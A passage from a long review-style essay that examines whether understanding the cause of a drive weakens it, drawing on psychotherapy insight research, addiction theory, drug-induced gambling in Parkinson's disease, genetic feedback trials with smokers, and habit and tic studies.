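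This is encouraging for the technique, but the researchers chose to divide the data at twelve weeks after looking at graphs of the results, which makes a significant difference easier to find. They recruited 69 of the 100 patients they wanted, so they could easily have missed a real effect on the primary outcome. Only 64% came to the one-year assessment. Even if transference work did relieve depression, the trial gives no particular reason to credit insight. Ulberg and colleagues suggest that criticising the therapist may have helped teenagers stop directing their anger at themselves, or that the teenagers were practising how to talk about a relationship. Either could help without a teenager understanding her past any better.

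### Knowing it and feeling it

Many therapists would say that these studies mix two kinds of insight. A patient with intellectual insight can describe her pattern correctly, as she might describe a friend's. A patient with emotional insight also feels the pattern as she recognises it. Freud had come to a similar view by 1910.

*A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a composite case. A therapist tells a patient that she needed support from her friend, as she had from her partner, and that when she felt her friend was too busy to notice, she gave up and withdrew. At first the patient just finds the idea interesting. Then she says it sounds right, starts to cry, and talks about how hopeless the loneliness feels.

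Høglend and Hagtvet (2019) reanalyzed the FEST data to test whether feeling matters. They looked at changes in both insight and affect tolerance, which is roughly how well a person can notice and bear her own feelings. For patients with poor relationships, both changes helped to explain the long-term benefit of transference work. Part of the effect of insight came through increased affect tolerance, so insight may have helped partly by making feelings easier to bear. The result held for patients' own reports as well as clinicians' ratings, which makes it less likely that one rater's impressions produced it. But both changes happened during the same year of treatment, so any conclusion about which came first depends heavily on the statistical model.

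Other research also suggests that emotion matters. Simply Psychology's *Emotional Changes & Outcomes In Psychotherapy* summarises a meta-analysis in which outcome correlated at 0.44 with experiencing, a measure of how fully patients attend to and explore their feelings in a session. That is higher than the 0.31 for insight, although the two figures come from different sets of studies and neither shows causation.

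In a thesis on four patients, Paserpskyte examined whether strong emotion leads to insight and insight then leads to recovery, using video recordings of 20 sessions of a therapy that deliberately stirs up emotion. The patients showed no more insight after the more emotional stretches than at other times, and insight did not explain the link between emotion and outcome. Four patients are too few to settle the question, but the result fits better with Høglend and Hagtvet's analysis, in which insight comes first and the ability to bear feelings follows.

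Kabrel and Aru (2025), in *Becoming Aware Through Internal Exploration*, suggest why intellectual insight might do so little. They ask readers to imagine a therapist who listens to a new patient's problem and immediately explains its causes and solution. Most therapists would expect this to fail even if the explanation were correct. Kabrel and Aru think the patient has to search her own memories and connect the explanation to them, or it stays an isolated fact. They add that awareness is not enough by itself and may achieve nothing unless the patient acts on it.

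Their example is only a thought experiment, but a small study reviewed by Zilcha-Mano and colleagues gives it some indirect support. Patients showed no more insight after a therapist's interpretation than after an open question that invited them to find a meaning themselves. If therapists could simply pass on insight, the interpretations should have produced more of it.

### Which comes first?

If a patient's depression lifts first, feeling better may have caused her gain in insight. To rule this out, researchers need to measure insight before the improvement they want it to explain.

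Jennissen, Connolly Gibbons and colleagues (2021), in *Insight as a mechanism of change in dynamic therapy*, studied 100 depressed patients whom a trial had randomly assigned to up to 16 sessions of psychodynamic or cognitive therapy. They measured insight and depression at the start and again in the second and fifth months. The psychodynamic patients who gained more insight in the first two months had a larger fall in depression over the next three. This is the order one would expect if insight relieves depression.

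Early gains in insight significantly predicted later relief in psychodynamic therapy but not in cognitive therapy. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant, so these results do not show that insight matters only in psychodynamic therapy. One result can be significant and the other not even when the true effects are similar.

Some other studies also found that insight increased before symptoms eased. Kabrel and Aru describe one in which patients whose self-understanding grew during therapy had less anxiety over the following six months, even after allowing for how their symptoms had changed during therapy. *Insight as a Dual-Perspective Construct* (Front, Yaffe-Herbst and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 12 patients in which a rise in insight at one session preceded milder complaints at the next.

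Front and colleagues' own study separates having insight from gaining it. They asked 393 patients at an Israeli university counselling centre how well they understood themselves, and asked a clinician the same about each patient. Patients tended to improve more when they and the clinician agreed at the start that their insight was low than when both agreed it was high. The less insightful patients also began with worse symptoms, so they had more room to improve. Patients whose insight grew more also tended to improve more. This second finding depends on a much smaller group, because only 98 people answered the follow-up questionnaire and only 36 had a follow-up interview. Each measure of insight was a single question.

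When insight comes before measured improvement, the improvement is less likely to have caused the insight, though early relief too slight for the scales to detect could still have come first. A third factor could also have raised insight quickly and relieved symptoms slowly.

Studying patients closer to the time they improve might help. Some patients have sudden gains, which are large drops in symptoms from one session to the next. The protocol for *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy*, published in October 2026, describes a study that will use measures of what happens in therapy to predict these drops and will interview patients by telephone shortly afterwards. The investigators note that asking patients why they feel better may itself give them new insight. They have not yet reported results. They call the study one of the first of its kind, which suggests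 that researchers know little about what happens just before a patient improves.

### Could a good relationship explain both?

The most obvious third factor is the therapeutic alliance, the trust between patient and therapist and their agreement about what they are trying to do. It predicts outcome about as well as insight does. A patient who trusts her therapist may tell him more and so come to understand more, while the trust itself makes her feel better.

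FEST gives some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A strong alliance predicted a good outcome whichever treatment the patient received, but transference work, the technique that raised insight, helped most when a patient with poor relationships also had a weak alliance with the therapist. If insight were only a by-product of getting on well with the therapist, we would expect transference work to help most when patients already trusted their therapists.

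The alliance may still be part of the explanation. Høglend suggests that a distrustful patient who talks openly about her suspicions may discover that the therapist doesn't retaliate. She would then understand herself better and have a relationship unlike her earlier ones, and the relationship may be what helps. FEST can't separate the effect of self-understanding from that of the relationship, because transference work provides both at once.

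More interpretation is not always better. In FEST, transference work seemed to harm patients who had mature relationships and a strong alliance, perhaps because talking about a relationship that is going well is awkward. Høglend regards the findings on alliance as preliminary. In an earlier experiment by his group, patients whose therapists made about one transference intervention per session did much better than those whose therapists made about six. These results would be hard to explain if self-understanding helped in any amount and however it was gained.

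### Does an insight have to be true?

A patient might also feel better because she has a story that makes sense of her suffering, whether or not it is true. In *Placebo insight*, the philosopher Jopling (2001) rejects the common belief that insights must be true to help. A related work, *Much ado to know myself*, compares some insights to sugar pills because they trigger the mind's own capacity to heal.

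If accuracy matters, patients should do better when their therapists' interpretations are more accurate. Researchers have usually measured accuracy by having raters read a patient's stories about other people and pick out a recurring pattern in what she wants from others, how they respond and how she reacts. Other raters then judge how closely the therapist's interpretations match that pattern.

Only two of the 18 studies in Zilcha-Mano and colleagues' review measured how accurate the therapist's interpretations were. One of them followed three patients and found that they explored their feelings more deeply after more accurate interpretations. The correlation was 0.54 for the patient who did best in therapy, and 0.28 and 0.25 for the other two. Earlier reviews found that accuracy predicted better outcomes, but could not show that it caused them. Patients who talk clearly about themselves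 may be easier to interpret accurately, and may do well anyway.

*Process research in psychodynamic psychotherapy* (2007), a Swiss study of 29 patients, found no link between the accuracy of interpretations and outcome, or between accuracy alone and the therapeutic alliance. But it covered only four introductory sessions, which is very little time for an interpretation to change anything. The paper cites an earlier study in which the accuracy of interpretations early in treatment had a correlation of 0.52 with the strength of the alliance later. Perhaps accuracy helps because patients feel understood, in which case the information in the interpretation would matter less than that feeling.

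All of these studies measure whether an interpretation fits the patient's own stories, not whether it correctly identifies causes. Suppose a therapist tells a man that he withdraws from his wife because his father used to ignore him. Raters could confirm from the man's stories that he withdraws when he feels ignored, but they could not check whether his father's behaviour made him like that. He might instead have inherited a sensitive temperament, perhaps from his father.

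Høglend cites research in which genetic differences account for 40 to 60% of the variation in borderline personality disorder, while the family environment that siblings share generally contributes little. Many therapists now accept that they have no special authority about what caused a patient's problems, and offer interpretations as guesses to explore together. If a patient gets better after accepting such a guess, her recovery is weak evidence that the guess was right, because a believable but wrong guess might have helped her just as much.

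## Does knowing the cause of an addiction reduce craving or use?

Addiction is a good way to test whether knowing the cause of a drive weakens it, because researchers know a good deal about how drugs produce cravings. In some patients with Parkinson's disease, doctors can even identify the medication that set off an urge to gamble. By contrast, a therapist who tells a man why he withdraws from his wife can rarely check the explanation.

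### How wanting can grow without liking

Many people start taking drugs because they enjoy them and carry on because stopping makes them feel ill. For much of the twentieth century, most researchers explained addiction this way. But this doesn't explain why people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, or why people get addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, defend a different explanation, which they first proposed in 1993. It starts with sensitization, the opposite of tolerance. When someone takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, the brain's dopamine systems can start to react more strongly to it. Some people are much more prone to this than others, partly because of their genes and past stress, and the change can last for years.

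The effect of sensitization on a person depends on what dopamine does. Robinson and Berridge concluded that it produces incentive salience, a pull towards rewards and the cues that go with them. They write this as "wanting", in quotation marks, because it can differ from what a person consciously wants. Many researchers once believed that dopamine produced pleasure, in which case sensitized users should enjoy their drug more and need less of it, but experiments on rats suggested otherwise. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate or drank on their own, but when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. They apparently still liked sugar but no longer wanted it.

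This pull becomes tied, through learning, to whatever regularly accompanies the drug, such as a pub, a lighter or a particular friend. A sensitized smoker may feel nothing unusual for hours, then badly want a cigarette for a while after seeing the lighter or vividly imagining smoking. Stress and excitement can make these urges stronger.

If this is right, a vulnerable person will want the drug more and more without enjoying it more. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder showed this pattern, as their wanting rose while their liking stayed high and steady. The theory also explains late relapses. Because sensitization lasts, the urge can return long after withdrawal, even in someone who expects little pleasure from the drug and wants to stay off it.

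Researchers can even make rats "want" something that hurts. They stimulated each rat's amygdala, which feeds into the dopamine system, whenever the rat came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after a touch or two, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks seemed as unpleasant as ever.

Robinson and Berridge apply their theory to only some of the people who take drugs. Only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy users stop by themselves in their thirties or forties.

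### Choosing a drug they took for a placebo

In one experiment described in the review, Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button delivered a very low dose of cocaine and the other delivered salt water. The dose was too low to produce any pleasure or any detectable change in the heart and circulation, and the users said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often. According to Fischman, they often insisted they had been trying both buttons equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine they described as a placebo, but would not work for a real placebo.

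These people were acting on a drive they didn't know they had. A person can't resist an urge she hasn't noticed, and she wouldn't know from learning about dopamine when an urge was affecting her.

The study is limited as evidence about understanding because it did not test whether telling users which button they preferred would change their behaviour. Some might have changed it at once. They may also have simply learned to press one button, without any "wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense. But the experiment does show that people's reports about a drug can be a poor guide to what they will do to get it.

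### What critics of the theory dispute

Some researchers still think that people with an addiction take drugs mainly to relieve distress, and that sensitization matters only early on. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people use drugs for relief, but reply that withdrawal usually fades within days or weeks, while the risk of relapse lasts much longer. Other researchers explain addiction largely as habit.

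Another dispute is whether the theory applies to opioids such as heroin. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, describe brain scans in which heroin made long-term users high without a detectable rise in dopamine. If opioids don't act through dopamine, the theory can't explain why people become addicted to them. Robinson and Berridge answer that these users were taking methadone and were scanned a day after a dose, when tolerance could have hidden the effect. Two studies of people who were not dependent on opioids did find a rise. They also point out that the scans are insensitive, and a change of 8 or 9% in the signal may mean a roughly fivefold increase in dopamine. They acknowledge that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. The theory seems better supported for cocaine and amphetamine,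 which provided most of its original evidence.

A more basic objection is that addiction isn't compulsive at all. People with addictions often respond to threats and rewards, and they choose when to take their drug, so some theorists regard drug use as a choice like any other. Robinson and Berridge agree that nobody is forced to take heroin the way a man is carried off by a strong wind, which was Aristotle's example of compulsion. They compare addiction to starvation. A starving person can refuse food once, or perhaps twenty times, but few people could refuse it every time, and a single failure may start a binge.

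This description is sensible, but it doesn't clearly distinguish a compulsion from a very strong desire. It does show why control over a lasting drive is fragile. A former smoker who resists 99% of her urges will still smoke sometimes if she has enough of them.

### Why an explanation might leave the craving alone

In *The Addict in Us all*, the philosophers Dill and Holton (2014) point out that the desire for a new gadget fades when the reviews are bad. On their account, a desire that comes from incentive salience depends instead on past rewards and present cues, so it can persist in someone who is convinced that its object is worthless.

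This would explain how some drives can be independent of what a person believes. Dill and Holton think it also applies to ordinary appetites, such as wanting more chocolate when already feeling slightly sick. On their account, reading about nicotine should have no direct effect on a craving triggered by a cue, though it might give the smoker a better reason to resist.

One of Robinson and Berridge's own examples complicates this. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to want a cigarette towards the end, when they will soon be able to have one. So cravings can depend on what a smoker expects. Robinson and Berridge attribute this to learning, with the aeroplane acting as a signal that no cigarette is coming, but a conscious belief might also contribute. Either way, knowing how nicotine works wouldn't change when the next cigarette is available.

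All of this is a prediction from a theory that rests heavily on animal experiments. Testing it requires people who know what caused their urge, since animals can't be taught the cause of theirs.

### Parkinson's patients with a new urge to gamble

Parkinson's disease damages the cells that supply dopamine to parts of the brain that control movement. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. These drugs improve movement, but some patients develop powerful new urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024), a German clinical guideline, reports that agonists multiply the risk of impulse control disorders by 2 to 3.5. In the largest survey, of more than 3,000 patients, 14% had such a disorder. Robinson and Berridge note that patients who take no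 medication are less likely than other people to have behavioural addictions, so the disease alone is unlikely to cause these urges.

*Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) reported 11 Mayo Clinic patients who developed pathological gambling while taking dopamine agonists for Parkinson's. Nine were taking pramipexole. Psychiatric News' *Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?* describes two of the patients. "Derrick", 41, had never gambled before and lost $5,000 on the internet within a few months. "George", 63, used to visit a casino about four times a year and had always kept to his limit. On the drug, he wanted to go two or three times a week and described the urge as an "incredible compulsion". It persisted even when he "logically knew it was time to quit".

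The doctors could follow up eight of the 11. All eight lost the urge to gamble excessively after reducing or stopping the drug. George gave it up abruptly, and two days later his urges rapidly faded, "like a light switch being turned off".

George's case separates judgement from motivation unusually well. He knew he should stop while he was still gambling, and his urge faded when the drug left his body. But he described knowing that it was time to leave the casino, not why he wanted to stay. Eleven patients without a comparison group are also weak evidence, although later studies have broadly confirmed that reducing the drug helps.

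A doctor who takes a patient off an agonist because of gambling will normally explain why, so the patient learns the cause at about the same time as they stop taking the drug. The speed of George's recovery suggests that stopping the drug mattered more than the explanation. A randomised trial could separate the two effects, but Witt and colleagues found none that tested reducing or stopping agonists for these disorders.

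Stopping the drug doesn't always end the urge, either. In one study that Witt and colleagues cite, all the patients who stopped their agonist recovered, as did 80% of those who reduced the dose. But in another, which followed 30 patients, the disorder became about half as severe over the first year, and up to half of the patients still had symptoms at the end. About 30% still had the disorder after two years. By then, something besides the original cause was apparently helping to sustain the urges, perhaps lasting sensitization or what the patients had learned while gambling. If an urge can persist after its original cause is removed, there is little reason to expect that merely learning the cause will end it.

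The drug is only a partial explanation, since most people who take it never develop the problem. Garlovsky, Simpson and Grunewald (2016), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's disease*, argue that a purely medical account leaves out important psychological factors. Doctors can identify what changed shortly before George began gambling heavily, but not everything that made him susceptible.

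### Patients who knew the cause and kept taking the drug

No study seems to have told patients what was causing their urges, kept the dose the same, and measured the urges before and after. That would be the ideal study, but it would be hard to run because doctors couldn't ethically hide the cause from a comparison group for long.

Some people with Parkinson's disease have probably known that their treatment was causing their impulsive-compulsive disorder while taking the same dose. *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* covers 46 patients, whose medical records nearly always named the Parkinson's treatment as the likely cause. Of the 43 who answered a question about it, 31 said they were aware that treatment could cause such disorders, and about half had noticed the connection themselves. Doctors left the treatment of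 15 of the 46 unchanged. These figures don't show what happened to the patients' urges.

Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) provide slightly more direct evidence in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*. They interviewed nine British patients whose sexual urges had increased greatly after they developed Parkinson's. Two of the men blamed the agonist ropinirole, were still taking it at an unreduced dose, and still had the urges. Knowing the likely cause had not cured them. It may have weakened their urges somewhat, but we can't tell, because nobody measured the urges before the men learned the cause. The study also can't show how often such knowledge works, because a patient whose urges vanished when he learned the cause would have had less reason to take part. All nine patients still had the problem when interviewed, including the six whose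 doctors had reduced or stopped the suspected drug.

*The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* compared 17 patients who had an active impulse disorder with 17 who did not. The patients with a disorder were at least as self-aware on every measure and more so on some, and they were more likely to agree that they acted without thinking. The researchers had expected them to be less self-aware. The study was small and measured whether patients knew how they behaved, not whether they knew why, but it suggests that a lack of self-knowledge isn't the main reason they give in to their impulses.

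Psychological treatment can apparently help some of these patients. In *Trial of CBT for impulse control behaviors affecting Parkinson patients*, researchers randomly assigned 27 patients to up to 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with a nurse, and 17 to a waiting list. They recruited people whose urges had persisted despite their neurologist's usual measures. According to *Predictors of Burden in Carers of Patients with Impulse Control Behaviors*, these measures could include changes of medication, so many of the patients had probably heard what was causing their urges and still had them.

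The patients who received therapy improved more than those on the waiting list. But everyone knew who was getting treatment, as NEJM Clinician points out, and people on a waiting list may expect to stay the same. The evidence review *Update on treatments for nonmotor symptoms of Parkinson's disease* rates the trial as low in quality and the therapy as "likely efficacious". The trial's main outcomes combined many symptoms, so they don't show whether patients felt weaker urges or managed them better. The trial also doesn't show that explaining the cause helped, since this kind of therapy also teaches people to change their behavior.

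### Telling smokers about their genes

Trials with smokers have a great advantage over the Parkinson's studies because researchers can randomly choose who receives information. In most of these smoking trials, the information was about the smoker's genetic risk of disease.

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined six studies of 2,663 smokers. Those who received feedback about their genetic risk were no more likely to quit than those who did not (odds ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35), though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The review also found no effect on people's motivation to change, or on drinking when the feedback was about alcohol-related risks. Most of the studies had methodological problems, and Hollands and colleagues rate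 the evidence as generally low quality.

*Impact of Genetic Notification on Smoking Cessation* (de Viron, Van der Heyden and colleagues, 2012), an earlier review that pooled only randomised trials, had more encouraging short-term results. Smokers who received genetic feedback were 1.55 times as likely to have quit when researchers checked within six months. At the last follow-up, which in some trials was a year after the feedback, the ratio was 1.03, or practically no difference. These results came from three groups of smokers, so the early benefit may be due to chance. If it is real, it fits the pattern in the first section, where a stronger reason to stop led people to try without making them much more likely to succeed.

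These trials only indirectly test whether knowing the cause of an addiction reduces craving or use. A woman who learns that she has a raised genetic risk of lung cancer learns what smoking might do to her, but not why she wants to smoke. If that news barely changes her behaviour, a lesson on nicotine receptors might plausibly change it even less, because it gives her no new reason to stop. But an explanation of the craving might work in some other way, for instance by making the craving seem less important when it comes.

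A recent Italian trial addresses the question more directly. Colombo, Veronese and colleagues (2026), in *The clinical usefulness of knowing CHRNA5 polymorphism genotype*, tested smokers for a variant near a gene that helps build the receptors nicotine binds to. Their earlier research had linked one version of the variant to more success in treatment. Two weeks after starting stop-smoking medication, 107 smokers heard their result from a psychologist, who read a standard text over the phone, while 112 didn't learn theirs. The groups did not differ significantly in how many were abstinent after one, three, six or twelve months.

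With only 219 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction, so it does not prove, as Colombo and colleagues say it does, that the information doesn't disturb quitting. Some smokers heard good news and others bad, and the effects might have cancelled out. Everyone received medication and counselling, and the researchers relied on smokers' own reports of whether they had quit and did not measure craving. Above all, one genetic variant is a very small part of why anyone smokes. The trial is evidence against the idea that learning a fact about one's biology brings a dramatic release from addiction, but we can learn little from it about the effect of a fuller explanation.

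### Can an explanation make things worse?

Someone who learns that her craving has a biological cause might decide she can't do anything about it. Wright, Aveyard and colleagues looked for this effect in 792 British smokers who were trying to quit with nicotine patches (*Is attributing smoking to genetic causes associated with a reduced probability*, 2007). About two-thirds thought their genes played some part in their smoking. They felt slightly less able to control their smoking than the others did, scoring 2.59 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.76.

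They were also less likely to have quit at every follow-up. After a year, 6.6% of them had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.1% of those who didn't think genes played a part. The difference was not statistically significant at any follow-up, and Wright and colleagues conclude that blaming one's genes may not deter quitting. However, after adjustment for dependence and other differences, the estimated odds ratio for quitting at one year was 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 1.05, which is consistent with either a substantial disadvantage or none.

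Even if the gap is real, the belief may not have caused it. The smokers who blamed their genes were more dependent on nicotine to begin with, and someone who has found it very hard to quit may reasonably conclude that her genes are the reason. Lower confidence doesn't seem to explain the association between the belief and quitting, because adjusting for perceived control hardly changed it. Nobody in the study had received a personal genetic result, so it concerns what smokers already believed, and telling them something new may have a different effect.

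For *Perceptions of cause and control of impulse control behaviours*, Delaney, Simpson and Leroi (2012) interviewed ten Parkinson's patients with impulse control disorders. Some blamed their medication, while others saw the behaviour as a way of coping with the disease, and these beliefs affected how controllable it seemed to them. Conceivably, a patient who blames his medication might stop trying to resist, or he might stop despising himself and ask his doctor for help.

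### How an explanation might help indirectly

A little evidence suggests that a biological explanation changes what people are willing to try. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which smokers imagined learning whether they had a gene for nicotine addiction. Those who imagined having it were less likely to say they would rely on willpower to quit, and more likely to say they would take bupropion, a medicine for quitting smoking. The smokers were only stating intentions in an imagined situation. But medication improves a smoker's chances of quitting, so the explanation could help her even if she craved cigarettes as much as ever and felt less in control.

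The indirect route is clearest in Parkinson's disease. Witt and colleagues recommend that doctors tell patients about the risk before prescribing an agonist. A patient who has been warned may recognise that the drug is causing his urge and report it before he loses his savings. In the study of 46 patients, doctors reduced the suspected drug in 20 cases and stopped it in 10. A patient who noticed the connection himself could prompt such a change, and his urge might then weaken because he was taking less of the drug.

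This works best when the cause is still present and someone can remove it. Our smoker can't undo fifteen years of nicotine. Some Parkinson's patients know which drug is to blame but can't give it up, because without it they would find it too hard to move or would suffer severe withdrawal.

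## Do habits weaken when people become aware of them?

People sometimes smoke without a craving. Our smoker may leave the office, stop at her usual spot by the door and have a cigarette in her hand before she has thought about it, so one might expect her to stop once she notices the habit.

### How a habit forms

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, set out the standard account of habit. When a person repeats a rewarding action in the same setting, her memory gradually links the action to features of that setting, such as the place, the time of day or what she did just before. Eventually the setting alone brings the action to mind, and people tend to do what comes to mind unless something stops them. She usually had a goal when she started, but the habit no longer depends on it, so a driver can reach for the seatbelt without thinking about safety.

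A habit in this sense differs from incentive salience because the cue triggers an action rather than a desire for a reward. The habit's strength is how strongly the setting triggers that action.

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested whether a habit persists when people no longer like what it brings them. They randomly gave each of 98 people at a campus cinema either hour-old or week-old popcorn. The participants watched 15 minutes of trailers, believing the study was about taste in films, and the researchers weighed the popcorn boxes before and after.

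People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale, by about 30% of the box. Those with a strong cinema popcorn habit ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, although they disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. When another 60 people ate popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos, even those with a strong cinema popcorn habit ate less of it when it was stale, by about 23% of the box.

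The result is a little less clear than it sounds. Habitual eaters in the cinema ate less when the popcorn was stale, by an estimated 10% of the box. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of this size can't rule out a real one. The researchers also recruited the two audiences separately, so the groups may have differed in more than the room they sat in.

In a second experiment, everyone sat in a cinema, but some people had to eat with their non-dominant hand. Among them, even habitual eaters ate much less stale popcorn than fresh, according to a USC news release, which suggests that switching hands made people pay attention to what they were eating. Switching hands may also just have interrupted a practised movement. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and nobody told the eaters that they had a habit.

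### Deciding to stop

People may keep a habit even after deciding to give it up. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. On average, the experiments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36, and intentions had less effect in circumstances where habits form easily.

Habit strength also predicts behaviour when researchers only observe people. In *Unhealthy snacking behavior and habit strength*, 1,103 people answered a questionnaire and later kept a snack diary for a week. The strength of their snacking habit was a better predictor of how much they snacked than their intention to eat healthily was. But all the predictors together explained only about 6% of the differences between people, and intentions predicted snacking no worse in people with strong habits than in people with weak ones. Gardner, Corbridge and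 McGowan (2015) point out in *Do habits always override intentions?* that much of the evidence that habits override intentions comes from behaviour that people both do habitually and intend to do, which makes the effects of habit and intention hard to separate.

A person's intention at the moment of temptation may matter more than their general resolve. Inauen and colleagues (2016) asked 45 young adults about their intentions and their snacks five times a day for a week. When someone's intention to avoid unhealthy snacks was one point stronger than usual, they ate about half as many over the next three hours. People whose intentions were stronger on average did not snack less than others. This is a reason to think that awareness in the moment might matter too.

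### People mistake their habits for moods

A person has to recognise a habit before she can understand it. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, asked 112 American college students why they drank coffee and tracked their coffee drinking in daily life. Habit strength predicted what the students did at least as well as their inner states did, but they thought tiredness was about twice as important as habit, as the researchers explained in an article for CNN (2022). An online experiment on helping, with 809 adults, found a similar gap.

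Participants still underestimated the role of habit when the researchers paid them to be accurate, and when they were explaining other people's behaviour. This makes it less likely that they were just trying to look sensible. Wood and Mazar suggest that people find habit an unsatisfying explanation, so they come up with another.

The comparison may overstate the influence of habit, though, because many measures of habit rely on people's reports of how often they have done something before, and past behaviour tends to predict future behaviour for reasons other than habit too. But if Mazar and Wood are right, someone who looks inward for the cause of her coffee drinking may well get it wrong. If she blames tiredness, for example, she might start going to bed earlier and still drink just as much coffee.

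### Watching for slips

*Can't Control Yourself?* (Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues, 2010) reports two diary studies that tested whether momentary awareness helps people hold back. For one week, 99 students wrote down every time they tried not to do something, and another 33 kept a similar diary for two weeks. They recorded what they had done to stop themselves, how often they had done the unwanted thing before, and whether they usually did it in the same place. Every few days they returned to rate how well each attempt had gone, from 1 to 7.

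The researchers counted an act as a strong habit if the student did it almost daily and usually in the same place. Typical examples were nail biting and staying up too late. Students had the most success with these habits when they watched themselves carefully and thought "don't do it", with an average rating of 3.83. Leaving the situation averaged only 2.81, perhaps because people often don't know what triggers a habit. Distraction was rated between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

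By contrast, for strong temptations, which students expected to feel good straight away, leaving the situation scored higher than watching oneself (5.00 versus 3.86). Quinn and colleagues think that paying close attention to a temptation can make it stronger. A cigarette can be both a habit and a temptation, but only 2 to 4% of the diary entries fell into both groups, too few to show what works in those cases.

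The students chose their own methods, so those who watched themselves closely may simply have been more determined. Quinn and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they created a small habit in 65 students and then told some of them to watch for mistakes.

The habit was a word association. Students repeatedly saw a cue such as "knee" beside an incomplete word, then said the completed word aloud. For some cues, one completion appeared three times out of four, which made it a strong habit. For others, two completions appeared equally often. After 400 trials, students studied short lists of these pairs, counted backwards for 30 seconds and tried to recall the words from the list they had just seen. When a list contained the rarer completion, they had to hold back the habitual one. The researchers told one group to be vigilant and think "don't make mistakes", told a second to think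 "do your best", and gave a third no advice.

To separate control from habit, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. Suppose a student deliberately recalls the right word with probability C. When she fails, she falls back on the habitual word with probability H. She will then give the habitual word with these probabilities:

- when it is correct, C + (1 − C)H
- when it is wrong, (1 − C)H

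For strong habits, students were right 79% of the time when the habitual word was correct and 62% of the time when it was not. If we count every error in the second case as the habitual word, they gave it wrongly 38% of the time. C is the rate at which they gave the habitual word correctly minus the rate at which they gave it wrongly, so it is 79 − 38, or 41%. H is the 38% error rate divided by 100 − 41, or 59%, which gives about 64%.

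Watching for mistakes raised the estimate of control to 50%, compared with 36% in each of the other groups. The estimate of habit did not differ significantly between the groups, but it did depend on practice, at 63% for the strong habits and 49% for the weak ones. On this evidence, watching for mistakes gives people more control over a habit but leaves its strength about the same.

This is the clearest example of that pattern in the human research, but it has limits. The vigilance instruction also told students to anticipate, as they studied the lists, which words would be hardest to remember. So they may have memorised the lists better, and the method would count that as control too. The calculation also assumes that control and habit work independently. Finally, a single laboratory session gives a habit little time to weaken.

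Quinn and colleagues doubt that people can watch themselves like this for long, because it takes effort and can leave them preoccupied with what they are trying not to do. They suggest doing it for a while to make room for a new habit, though the old one may still come back.

### Habit reversal training

Therapists use a more structured kind of awareness to treat tics, which are sudden, repeated movements or sounds. *European clinical guidelines for Tourette syndrome and other tic disorders* (Andrén, Jakubovski and colleagues, 2021) describes the main method, habit reversal training. Tics have a neurological basis and are not habits in Wood's sense, but people can suppress them temporarily, and stress or particular situations can make them worse.

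The therapist and patient list the tics and usually start with the most bothersome. In awareness training, the patient learns to notice the tic as it happens and then to recognise the signals that precede it, including the urge that many patients feel. She then learns a competing response to use when she notices the tic or these signals. This is a movement that makes the tic physically impossible, generally uses the same muscles and is easy to hold for a while. For example, someone whose head jerks to one side might gently tense her neck to keep it still.

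The effect of awareness by itself is much less clear. In *Habit Reversal Training and Variants of Decoupling* (2022), Moritz, Penney and colleagues cite earlier work that identified awareness training and the competing response as the most effective parts of the package. But Andrén and colleagues list self-monitoring among the tic treatments that lack support from randomised trials. So there is some reason to think awareness contributes, but little evidence that it would be enough on its own.

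The tic trials are more informative about education because many compared behaviour therapy with sessions that taught patients about tics, including their causes. In one trial of 110 children and teenagers, behaviour therapy lowered the average score on a 50-point tic scale from 19.8 to 11.4, and medication lowered it from 24.1 to 15.7. With education alone, the average went from 22.0 to 21.7.

Two larger trials compared a behavioural package built around habit reversal with education plus supportive therapy. In the trial with children, scores fell from 24.7 to 17.1 with the behavioural package and from 24.6 to 21.1 with education and supportive therapy. The trial with older teenagers and adults had a similar result. A later trial, which treated 61 children in groups, found no significant difference between the behavioural package and education.

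Education covers much more than the causes of tics, so these trials don't isolate the effect of understanding those causes. But if that understanding greatly reduced tics, the education groups should have improved more than they did. The behavioural packages usually included education too, so the practical training probably produced most of the extra benefit.

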